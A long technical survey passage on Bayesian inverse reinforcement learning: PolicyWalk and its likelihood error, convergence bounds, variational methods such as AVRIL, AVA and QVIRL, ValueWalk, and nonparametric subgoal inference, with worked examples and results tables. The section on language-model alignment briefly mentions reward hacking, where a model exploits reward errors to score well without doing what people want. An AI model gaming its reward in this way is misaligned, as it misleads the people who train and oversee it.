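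Under the stored policy, B is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and crossing from A to B is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Staying in A for one more step and then crossing is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, so the stored policy is no longer optimal. Policy iteration replaces it with going to A and staying there. In B, staying now has a Q-value of 0.65 and crossing has 0.70. Under the Boltzmann model, the guard stays in B with a probability of about 0.378, down from 0.5 under the old reward. For four observations the ratio is (0.378/0.5)⁴, or about 0.33, so the walk accepts the proposal about one time in three.

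### The missing normaliser

This calculation used the Boltzmann model with its normaliser. The 2007 paper instead writes the posterior as

P(R | O) ∝ exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) × P(R)

and treats everything else as a constant that cancels from the acceptance ratio. But the normaliser Z(s, R) depends on the reward, so it doesn't cancel. In the guard's case, the new reward raises the Q-value of staying in B from 0.60 to 0.65. The paper's formula gives a ratio of exp(10 × 4 × 0.05), or about 7.4, so the walk would always accept a reward that makes the guard's behaviour less probable.

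As with the courier's routes, the formula favours any reward that raises all the values at once. If every state's reward rises by c in a task that goes on forever, every Q-value rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With k observations, the density in the paper's formula is multiplied by exp(αkc/(1 − γ)), although the change has no effect on behaviour. For α = 1, γ = 0.9, k = 10 and c = 0.1, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The normalised model avoids the error because the numerator and every term in the sum for Z grow by the same factor, exp(αc/(1 − γ)). (In a task that ends, such as the worker's delivery to the dock, adding a constant can change behaviour, because a longer run collects it more often.)

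Under a uniform prior, the paper's density is highest when every state has the maximum reward Rmax, because no Q-value can exceed Rmax/(1 − γ). Every action is optimal under that reward, so it doesn't explain the demonstrator's choices. A Laplace prior gives more weight to rewards near zero, but it must be very narrow to offset this effect. With one observation per state, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, raising positive rewards by a constant still increases the density unless σ is below 0.05.

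The paper's formula is of some use because it tends to assign higher rewards to states the demonstrator visits often. But it ignores the alternative actions, so a state that every action leads to gets as much credit as one the demonstrator went out of the way to reach. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the formula an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the method. It is easy to fix by computing Z for each observed state and including it in the acceptance ratio, since the algorithm already has the Q-values this needs. Choi and Kim write the likelihood with this normaliser, as do Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

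### How quickly the walk converges

A random walk is useful only if it gets close to the posterior in a reasonable number of steps. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within an error of ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, where N is the number of states, if the prior is uniform and Rmax is of order 1/N.

The proof relies on a result that David Applegate and Ravi Kannan published in 1991, which applies to densities whose logarithm is nearly concave. A concave function has a single peak with no valleys, and b measures how far the logarithm can depart from that shape. The bound on the number of steps contains the factor e^(2b). For the 2007 posterior, one can take

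b = 2αkRmax/(1 − γ)

If Rmax is of order 1/N, where N is the number of states, b and e^(2b) stay bounded as the problem grows. The published proof has N in place of the number of observations k, so it also requires k to grow no faster than N.

However, b is also the largest possible difference in log density between any two reward functions, so the theorem guarantees fast convergence by limiting how strongly the data can favour one over another. Take 1,000 states, Rmax = 1/1,000, α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The Q-values of two actions in the same state can then differ by at most 0.018, so under any permitted reward function the best action is at most 1.8% more probable than the worst. This assumes, in effect, that the demonstrator acts almost at random. Suppose there are two actions in each state and the observer sees 1,000 choices, all optimal under some reward function. That function can make the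 observed choices at most about 8,000 times as probable as random choice would, which is weak evidence for inferring the unknown rewards of 1,000 states.

Ramachandran and Amir say that the limit on Rmax is not really a restriction, because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing its optimal policy. Rescaling any given reward does preserve its optimal policy, but by then the walk has sampled from the wrong posterior. Shrinking the rewards by a factor of N with α fixed changes the likelihood in the same way as dividing α by N. To preserve the original posterior, the observer would have to multiply α by N. With the numbers above and only ten observations, b would then be 200, and the bound on the number of steps would contain a factor of e⁴⁰⁰.

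Adding the missing normaliser doesn't remove this problem. When the rewards are tiny, the log density still varies only within a narrow range, so a similar theorem holds with different constants and the same weakness. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the theorem doesn't apply to infinite state spaces, and that its bounds soon become too loose to be informative for large finite ones. They consider the computation needed at each step a more serious obstacle, because every new reward requires recomputing the Q-values.

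An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so measured running times are more informative. Bajgar and colleagues ran PolicyWalk with the normalised likelihood and a Gaussian prior on small grids, using 50 demonstration steps. On the nine-state grid they collected a million samples, because neighbouring samples were so similar, and the resulting posterior did not differ significantly from their own sampler's. PolicyWalk therefore reached the right answer, but its running time rose steeply with the number of states. The equivalent of one independent sample took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144.

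Researchers still use PolicyWalk for small problems, often with faster ways of proposing new rewards. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves.

### The experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One learned by Q-learning, which improves its estimates of the Q-values by trial and error, with the learning rate set so that its policy came reasonably close to the optimal one but did not converge to it. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly less than the task's horizon.

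Neither demonstrator makes mistakes quite as the Boltzmann model assumes. A short-sighted planner always ignores rewards beyond its horizon, and a learner that has not converged can have the same wrong estimate each time it returns to a state. The experiments are therefore a mild test of whether the method tolerates a wrong behavioural model, though both demonstrators were fairly good.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method, using a uniform prior, with Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes optimal behaviour. They measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the policy loss under the true reward. They report a substantial improvement on both measures for both demonstrators, but present the results only as graphs. For a 16-state problem, they also plotted sampled rewards for two of the states against true rewards that had led to the same trajectory, and found the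 two distributions very close.

Ramachandran and Amir filled the dungeon games with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards. The graph of these results shows only the error in the reward, not whether the better prior also led to better play.

Choi and Kim's later experiments suggest that the two do not always go together. They ran the posterior-mean method with a uniform prior and with the correct Gaussian prior on grids whose reward weights came from a Gaussian distribution. Each weight set the reward for a block of squares, and the method was given ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. Smaller numbers in the table are better.

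| Grid and number of weights | Reward error, uniform | Reward error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The correct prior cut the error in the reward by about three quarters in every case, but it reduced the policy loss only in the two problems with more weights. Much of the improvement was in reward values that had little effect on the best policy. Choi and Kim give no results for the method on problems with 576 or 1,024 weights.

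Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got much less encouraging results when they tested the 2007 posterior on random MDPs and mazes, with demonstrators that followed a Boltzmann model. On Ramachandran's advice, they started the walk from Ng and Russell's solution, and other starting points generally did worse. The walk improved on its starting point only slightly, and on average the resulting policies were no better than the demonstrator's. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's own sampler, which included the normaliser and estimated α, did beat the demonstrator.

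They attribute the poor result to a very restrictive prior. Their version of the 2007 method used the formula without the normaliser, which is another plausible cause. We can't separate the two explanations using this comparison, because their own sampler differed from the 2007 method in several ways.

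## Making the inference affordable

PolicyWalk is slow because it takes many steps and has to solve a planning problem at each one. In 2012, Michini and How found ways to reduce the number of steps. Since 2021, researchers have mostly tried to avoid the planning.

### Why the walk is slow

Solving the MDP again for each proposed reward is quick on a small grid. In larger problems, the usual tool is a neural network trained to estimate the Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar point out that training such a network can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat the training thousands of times.

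Michini noticed that PolicyWalk also spends many of its steps on states far from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator always walks from the middle of a building to the lower-left room, and the algorithm proposes a slightly higher reward for one square in the upper-right room. The optimal policy still leads to the lower left, so the Q-values along the recorded paths barely change, and the likelihood barely changes either. If the prior is fairly flat, the acceptance ratio is close to 1, and the algorithm nearly always accepts the higher reward, just as it would a slightly lower one. The estimate for that square therefore drifts up and down, and each of these steps requires as much planning as a useful one.

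The sampler wanders because the observer doesn't know the reward in the upper-right room, except that it can't be so high that the demonstrator should have gone there. A correct sampler has to cover all the remaining possibilities, which takes many steps, so the average reward settles slowly.

### Concentrating on the demonstrated states

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, focus the inference on states similar to those the demonstrator visited. The observer supplies a kernel k(s, s′), a function that measures how similar two states are. The relevance of a state is then

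ρ(s) = (1/Z) Σ k(s, s′)

where the sum runs over the recorded states s′, and Z scales the highest relevance to 1. To make a proposal, the algorithm draws a state at random and keeps it with probability ρ(s). Otherwise it draws again. It then raises or lowers that state's reward by δ, as PolicyWalk does. With a constant kernel, every state is equally relevant and the method reduces to PolicyWalk.

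The second change is a cooling schedule, which comes from an optimisation method called simulated annealing. The algorithm accepts a proposed reward R̃ with probability

min{1, (P(R̃ | O)/P(R | O))^(1/T)}

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. The lower T is, the more often the algorithm rejects proposals that reduce the posterior probability, so it climbs more directly towards a peak.

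### Room World

Michini tested both changes on Room World, a 15 × 15 grid divided by walls into five rooms. The lower-left room has positive rewards, a block in the centre room has negative ones, and all other squares have a reward of zero. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, and otherwise goes to one side or fails. The demonstrator takes the optimal action with probability 0.95 and a random one otherwise. It provides 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The prior has its highest peak at zero and smaller peaks at the lowest and highest possible rewards.

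| Method | Speed of convergence | Final 0-1 policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | about 600 steps | about 500 |
| With cooling | about 3 times faster | about 500 |
| With cooling and a kernel | about 10 times faster | about half as much |

The 0-1 policy loss is the number of recorded actions, out of 5,000, that differ from the optimal policy for the current reward estimate. The true optimal policy should have a loss of about 190 if each state has a single best action, because the demonstrator sometimes acts at random and a random action is optimal about one time in four. The versions with a kernel came fairly close to this figure. They also used cooling, and the kernel made them about three times faster than cooling alone.

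Michini tried two widths for the kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two squares. With σ = 1, a neighbouring square has a similarity of 0.61, and a square two steps away has 0.14. With σ = 0.1, a neighbour's similarity is about 10⁻²², so the algorithm effectively infers rewards only for squares the demonstrator visited. The narrow kernel converged faster because it left fewer rewards to infer, but its final loss was higher. One likely reason is that, with the narrow kernel, the algorithm can't explain a detour by lowering the rewards of the squares the demonstrator avoided.

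The kernel changes how often the algorithm proposes a new reward for each state. In principle, this affects only the speed of the walk, not its long-run distribution, as long as every state has some relevance. The difference in final loss therefore suggests that the walks had not fully explored the posterior. In 1,000 steps over 225 states, PolicyWalk proposed a change to each state's reward only about four times on average. The 0-1 loss can level off long before the average reward does.

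The likelihood is another weakness of the experiment. Michini gives the correct Boltzmann formula for one action, but the formula for the whole record has the wrong normaliser, which covers only records that repeat one action in every state, such as always going up. Suppose two states have opposite best actions, each better by 1, and the demonstrator chooses correctly in both. With α = 0.95, the value used in the experiment, the formula gives 1.29, which cannot be a probability. Multiplying the single-action probabilities gives the correct value, 0.52.

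### What the speed-up costs

The cooling schedule in Room World was 1/T = 25 + i/50, where i is the step number. The algorithm therefore samples from the posterior raised to a power that starts at 25 and reaches 45 by step 1,000. This has the same effect as counting the prior and every recorded action at least 25 times. If a proposed reward is half as probable as the current one, PolicyWalk accepts it half the time, but the cooled version accepts it at most once in about 34 million tries.

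Such a walk searches for the posterior's mode and no longer measures uncertainty. For the courier, the posterior gave "A is better" 84% and "the routes are equal" 16%. Raising the posterior to the power 25 reduces the probability of "equal" to about 10⁻¹⁸. An observer who read this as a measure of confidence would stop collecting evidence far too early. The average of the samples is also no longer the posterior mean, so Ramachandran and Amir's result about the policy with the lowest expected loss doesn't apply.

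The search may also stop at the wrong peak. Simulated annealing normally starts at a high temperature so that the search can cross regions of low probability before it settles, but a schedule that begins at a power of 25 is already at a low temperature.

The kernel hides uncertainty in a different way, by leaving states with very low relevance at their most probable value under the prior, which is zero in Room World. Every sample then has the same reward for the unvisited room, as if the observer were certain of it. If the room contained a hazard, an agent following a policy based on these samples would walk into it whenever the shortest path led that way. The observer can avoid this false certainty by drawing the rewards of low-relevance states from the prior after the run.

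### Replacing the sampler with optimisation

The kernel and the cooling schedule reduce the number of steps, but each step still requires planning. Chan and van der Schaar removed this requirement in 2021 with AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning). It uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts the parameters to find the one closest to the posterior. AVRIL uses normal distributions, and a neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward for each state or state-action pair.

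This leaves the problem of finding the Q-values for a whole distribution of rewards. AVRIL uses a shortcut in which a second network learns a single set of Q-values. For a recorded action a in state s, followed by a′ in state s′, these Q-values imply a reward of

r̂ = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

AVRIL trains both networks at once to maximise the following sum over the record:

Σ [log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(r̂)]

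Here q is the estimated distribution of the reward for that state and action. The first term is the Boltzmann log-likelihood, which alone would train the second network to copy the demonstrator. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. The third term keeps the two networks consistent by making the implied reward probable under q, and λ sets the weight of this term.

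AVRIL can learn from a fixed record without knowing the dynamics, which matters in medicine, where a half-trained policy can't be tested on patients. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to predict when doctors put patients on a ventilator or gave them antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods they compared. As one would expect, the inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average. In three simulated control tasks, AVRIL matched the demonstrator with at most 15 demonstrations, though some pure imitation methods needed fewer.

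The database contains no true reward, so the medical test measures agreement with what the doctors did, including any mistakes. The demonstrator's mistakes also affect the formula for r̂, which uses the demonstrator's actual next action where the standard Boltzmann model uses the best one. AVRIL therefore values an action as if the demonstrator would make the same later mistakes again.

The shortcut also distorts the uncertainty. Suppose the prior for each reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the implied reward for some action is 0. If λ is below 1, the sum above is highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ. That variance is the same whether the demonstrator took the action once or a thousand times, because each repetition adds the same terms again. In a real posterior, the variance would depend on the data instead of on λ, which the observer chose.

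### The language-model version

Cai, Yuan and colleagues adapted AVRIL to train language models in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). They treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics are deterministic. One output layer of the model gives Q-values for the possible next tokens, and another gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each point in the text.

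Cai and colleagues call the method AVA and train it in two ways. The first uses example texts and the same objective as AVRIL, so it is ordinary supervised training plus the two terms that involve the reward. The second uses pairs of texts, one of which people preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one, and a further term pushes the final reward of the preferred text above that of the rejected one.

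The usual way to learn a reward from preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Cai and colleagues trained small reward models by both methods and measured how often each model gave the preferred text the higher reward.

| Preference data | Starting model | Bradley–Terry | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
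| Harmlessness | GPT-2 | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Harmlessness | BART | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2 | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness | BART | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Summaries | GPT-2 | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Summaries | BART | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Removing the terms that involve the reward distribution reduced AVA's accuracy by between 0.8 and 9.5 percentage points, which suggests they contributed to the improvement. The benefit mostly disappeared when Cai and colleagues used the rewards to train Llama 2, a larger model. On helpfulness, the model trained with AVA's rewards beat the one trained with Bradley–Terry rewards in 1.8% of comparisons, lost in 1.0% and tied in the rest. On summaries, it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%. With only example texts to learn from, AVA had a larger lead over supervised training, winning 58.1% to 34.7% on general instructions and 47.0% to 43.3% on mathematics.

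Cai and colleagues interpret these results as a reduction in reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its reward function to score well without doing what people want. Their experiments don't test this directly. The researchers also use only the mean reward for further training and don't check whether the standard deviations are accurate, so the results concern better reward estimates, not better uncertainty estimates.

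*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does use the uncertainty. It infers a distribution over the weights of a language model's reward, using a Gaussian prior, a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a variational approximation. It treats a wide posterior as a sign that many rewards fit the behaviour. But a posterior can also be wide because there is little data, and a variational approximation can make it too narrow.

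### Learning the likelihood from solved tasks

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids Q-values. It requires demonstrations from earlier tasks with known rewards. For example, a hospital may have treatment records with notes in which doctors stated their goals. The method estimates how probable an action is under a candidate reward from what demonstrators did when pursuing similar rewards.

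It does this by kernel density estimation, which estimates a probability from the number and closeness of nearby examples. If example j consists of a state sⱼ, an action aⱼ and a known reward Rⱼ, the estimated likelihood is

P(s, a | R) = Σ wⱼ(R) × K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ))

Here K is larger for more similar state-action pairs. The weights wⱼ(R) are larger for examples whose reward is closer to R, and they add up to one. A standard sampler can then draw rewards from the posterior without solving the MDP at each step.

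Mandyam and colleagues prove that with unlimited data from both the old tasks and the new one, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true reward. The proof requires the old tasks to cover the whole range of possible rewards. This is demanding because the estimated likelihood is a weighted average of behaviour in the old tasks. With only two old tasks, for example, every candidate reward predicts some mixture of the same two behaviours.

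Mandyam and colleagues' experiments used two to four old tasks. On a 2 × 2 grid, their posterior was closer to the true reward than the posteriors from AVRIL or from Ramachandran and Amir's method. On a 5 × 5 grid, the mean reward led to the correct corner but was wrong in some other squares. Kernel density estimation works poorly with many unknowns, so for larger problems they describe the reward by a few features. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 recorded actions from the new task, their method had a lower policy loss than AVRIL.

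Their method had more information than standard AVRIL, which was given only the new task. They also tested a version of AVRIL whose prior used the mean and variance of the old rewards, and its results varied much more from run to run. Old tasks can therefore help if their rewards are known and their demonstrators were competent, since the method assumes those demonstrators acted optimally.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

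Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes only a subtraction. Bajgar and colleagues use this fact in ValueWalk, a sampler from 2024 that proposes Q-values and computes the reward they imply:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the next actions a′. ValueWalk then computes the likelihood from the proposed Q-values and the prior probability from the implied reward.

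When rewards depend only on the state, the same method works with one value per state. In the earlier example of the guard with two rooms and γ = 0.5, suppose the algorithm proposes values of 0.8 for room A and 0.7 for room B. The best next state from either room is A, so the implied rewards are 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3 for B. PolicyWalk had to run policy iteration to find the values for these rewards.

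Equal volumes in the space of Q-values do not always correspond to equal volumes in the space of rewards, so ValueWalk multiplies the prior density by a determinant. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice. The calculation also gives the slope that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs for its long moves. The table shows how many seconds each method needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

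| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Longer moves account for a factor of about 13, and working with values accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. Unlike cooling, this speed-up does not change the posterior.

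The nine-state grid had a goal worth 10 and an obstacle worth −30. ValueWalk's samples included slightly negative rewards for the goal, which were possible because reaching it ended the run and the demonstrator might have wanted to escape from worse states. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower for some states, and the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely improbable under them. AVRIL also assigned the obstacle a reward no worse than that of most other squares. The demonstrator never stepped on the obstacle, but without the dynamics, deliberate avoidance could not be inferred from this. A version of AVRIL with access to the dynamics corrected this second error.

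For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that gives the Q-values. On the three control tasks from the AVRIL paper, it reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations. But it took 2 to 19 hours to run, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### A distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL), from August 2026, combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's shortcut. QVIRL learns a joint normal distribution over the optimal Q-values, whereas AVRIL learns a single set of them. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation. It also places each state-action pair in an abstract space where nearby pairs have strongly correlated Q-values. These correlations are necessary because differences between Q-values can be inferred from the demonstrations much better than their overall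 level.

To get from Q-values to rewards, QVIRL has to subtract the value of the best next action. This value is the maximum of several normal variables, which is not normal. QVIRL therefore uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961, which combines the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of about 0.56, because the larger of the two is probably above 0.

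A second approximation gives the action probabilities when the Q-values are uncertain. It shrinks each difference between Q-values, and shrinks it more when the difference is more uncertain. In the courier example with α = 2, if route A is known to be better by exactly 1, the courier takes it with probability 0.88. If the difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability falls to about 0.79.

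The paper compares QVIRL with AVRIL on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each and ValueWalk as the reference.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Performance of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

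Ideally, a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. The performance scale runs from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an optimal one, so AVRIL did worse than a random policy here. Its results depended heavily on λ. Its distribution stayed close to the prior when λ was low and shrank almost to a point when λ was high. The comparison used the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on separate grids.

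QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. In tests on two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL also assigned higher probabilities than the other methods to the demonstrator's actions in games it had not trained on. Its uncertainty estimates are good enough to guide active learning, in which the observer chooses what to ask the demonstrator next.

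The evidence that QVIRL's intervals are accurate comes from the small grids, where they can be checked against ValueWalk's. In continuous environments, QVIRL trains on small batches of data and needs an extra setting to balance the prior against the likelihood, so the width of the posterior again depends partly on the observer's choice. QVIRL also learns its uncertainty only in the states it trains on. Uncertainty matters most in states the demonstrator never visited, so the paper recommends adding states from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy.

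## Demonstrations that pursue several goals: Michini and How's subgoal method

The methods so far infer one reward for the whole record. This suits a worker who always delivers to the same dock, but many tasks have several parts, such as fetching a tool and later putting it back. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2012, lets the demonstrator's goal change from step to step. Its method, BNIRL, infers both the goals and how many there are.

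### Why one reward cannot explain a round trip

Suppose a caretaker walks along a corridor from the office to the gate and back, passing three places each way. At each place, the record contains one step towards the gate and one towards the office.

If the reward depends only on the state, the Q-values at each place are the same on the way out and on the way back. The Boltzmann model then gives a step towards the gate the same probability p both times. The two steps recorded at each place, one in each direction, therefore have a joint probability of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For all six steps the maximum is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, which requires a reward that makes the caretaker indifferent at all three places. If the reward is at the gate, all three steps home are mistakes. If the observer instead allows for a change of goal at the gate, and assumes that the caretaker steps the right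 way 90% of the time, the six steps have a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

A loop causes the same trouble even if the demonstrator never passes a place twice in different directions. Suppose that moves are reliable and the demonstrator can also stand still. Under any single reward function, standing still forever at the place with the highest reward on the loop is at least as good as walking round from there. Walking round can be optimal only if every place on the loop has the same reward, and then standing still is optimal too.

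The observer can avoid this problem by adding memory to the state. If the state records whether the caretaker has reached the gate, one reward is enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) mentions this option, but what to add depends on the task, so the observer must know in advance what the demonstrator was keeping track of.

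### Subgoals and the Chinese restaurant process

Michini and How instead divide the recorded steps into groups and give each group a very simple reward. A subgoal is a state g with the reward function

R_g(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise

where c is a positive constant. A subgoal can also be a set of states that share some feature, such as all the doorways in a building.

The prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process. Its name comes from a story about customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and tend to join tables that are already popular. Here the customers are the recorded steps and the tables are the groups. If zᵢ is the group of step i, and Cⱼ of the earlier steps are in group j, then

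P(zᵢ = j | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) = Cⱼ / (i − 1 + η) for an existing group j

P(zᵢ = new | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) = η / (i − 1 + η) for a new group

The parameter η controls how readily new groups form. Suppose η = 1, and seven of the first ten steps head for the gate and three for the office. Before seeing the eleventh action, the observer gives that step a 7/11 probability of belonging to the gate group, 3/11 of belonging to the office group and 1/11 of starting a new one. The expected number of groups grows roughly as η log N, where N is the number of steps. With η = 1, it is about 5 for 75 steps and between 7 and 8 for 1,000. The method is called nonparametric because the observer doesn't fix the number of groups beforehand.

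The order of the steps doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. This makes the calculations easier, but it means the prior ignores time. Under this prior, a caretaker who heads for the gate for five steps and then for the office for five is as probable as one who switches between them after every step.

### The model and the sampler

In BNIRL's model, the demonstrator picks a group for each step according to the Chinese restaurant process. If the group is new, the demonstrator draws its subgoal from a prior P(g). The demonstrator then chooses an action by the Boltzmann model, using the Q-values for that subgoal's reward. The joint probability of the recorded actions, the grouping z and the J subgoals is

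P(z) × P(g₁) × … × P(g_J) × P(a₁ | s₁, g(z₁)) × … × P(a_N | s_N, g(z_N))

where g(zᵢ) is the subgoal of step i's group. There are far too many possible groupings to list, so Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, an MCMC method that redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed.

1. For each state the demonstrator visited, compute the Q-values for a reward at that state alone. Put all the steps in one group with a randomly drawn subgoal.
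2. For each group j, redraw the subgoal. The probability of a candidate g is proportional to P(g) multiplied by P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) for every step i in the group.
3. For each step i, remove it from its group and redraw the group. An existing group j has weight Cⱼ × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ), where Cⱼ now counts all the other steps in that group. A new group has weight η × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g), with g drawn from the prior.
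4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and report the most frequent combination of groups and subgoals.

For example, suppose the caretaker takes a step towards the office, and seven of the other steps are in the gate group and three are in the office group. The step has a probability of 0.1 if the subgoal is the gate and 0.9 if it is the office. The weights are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 for the gate group and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the office group. If η = 1 and the newly drawn subgoal also lies towards the office, a new group has a weight of 0.9. The step then has about a 63% chance of joining the office group, a 21% chance of starting a new group and a 16% chance of joining the gate group.

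In the 2012 paper, the subgoal update has a sum over the group's steps where the list above has a product. The sum must be a mistake, because the actions are independent given the groups and subgoals, so their probabilities multiply. The paper's own joint probability is a product over observations, as it is in Michini's thesis and in the account by Šošić and colleagues.

Suppose one candidate gives each of 50 steps a probability of 0.8 and another gives each a probability of 0.4. Summing these probabilities makes the first candidate only twice as probable as the second, however long the record is, while multiplying them makes it 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as probable. A sampler that used the sum would keep switching between candidates, so the accurate subgoals in Michini and How's experiments suggest that their program used the product.

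Michini and How also prove that, if the data come from the model, the most frequent sample in the long run minimises the expected value of a loss that is 0 when every group and subgoal is correct and 1 otherwise. (The 2012 paper swaps these two values, and the thesis corrects them.) This loss is much stricter than the 0-1 policy loss, which counts disagreements about actions. The theorem doesn't establish how many samples are enough.

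### Three grid experiments

Michini and How tested BNIRL on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. The demonstrator can move in eight directions or stay put, and a move goes in the chosen direction 70% of the time. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

In the first experiment, the demonstrator visits three subgoals in turn. The 0-1 policy loss, averaged over 25 runs, reached its minimum after about 40 iterations. After 100 iterations, the method had found all three subgoal locations, but it had not settled on a group for some steps that fit more than one subgoal.

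The second experiment uses five demonstrations of 15 actions each and a single reward, a randomly weighted sum of the distances to six landmarks. Michini and How compared BNIRL with Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL and with two methods that don't compute a posterior. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the demonstrator's average features. Maximum-margin planning searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are better than the alternatives by a clear margin. All the methods reached the same minimum loss, but Bayesian IRL took about 100 iterations and the others took at most 20. The thesis gives the running times.

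| Method | Seconds to start | Seconds per iteration | Iterations | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Maximum margin | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 |

BNIRL starts slowly because it first solves one planning problem for each distinct state in the demonstrations. After that it needs no more planning, whereas the other methods plan again at every iteration. BNIRL is therefore better suited to short demonstrations with many goals than to large amounts of data about a single goal. Michini chose an example in which BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method took similar total times, and none of the programs was optimised, so the totals are only a rough guide.

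In the third experiment, the demonstrator walks a loop through four subgoals, the last of which is the starting point. The loss of the three rival methods did not converge. BNIRL performed almost exactly as before and found all four subgoals.

The first and third experiments are good evidence that BNIRL can find subgoals, because the true ones were known. The second is weaker evidence, because the loss covers only the recorded steps. With enough subgoals, BNIRL could fit almost any path, for instance by treating each place on it as the subgoal of the step before, so a low loss on the recorded steps doesn't show that the method would choose well anywhere else.

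BNIRL also cannot represent places the demonstrator wants to avoid, because its subgoals carry only positive reward. If the demonstrator walks around a patch of wet floor, BNIRL may explain the detour by putting a subgoal at the corner of the path. A robot that follows this subgoal would still take the detour after the floor had dried.

### Slips and changes of goal

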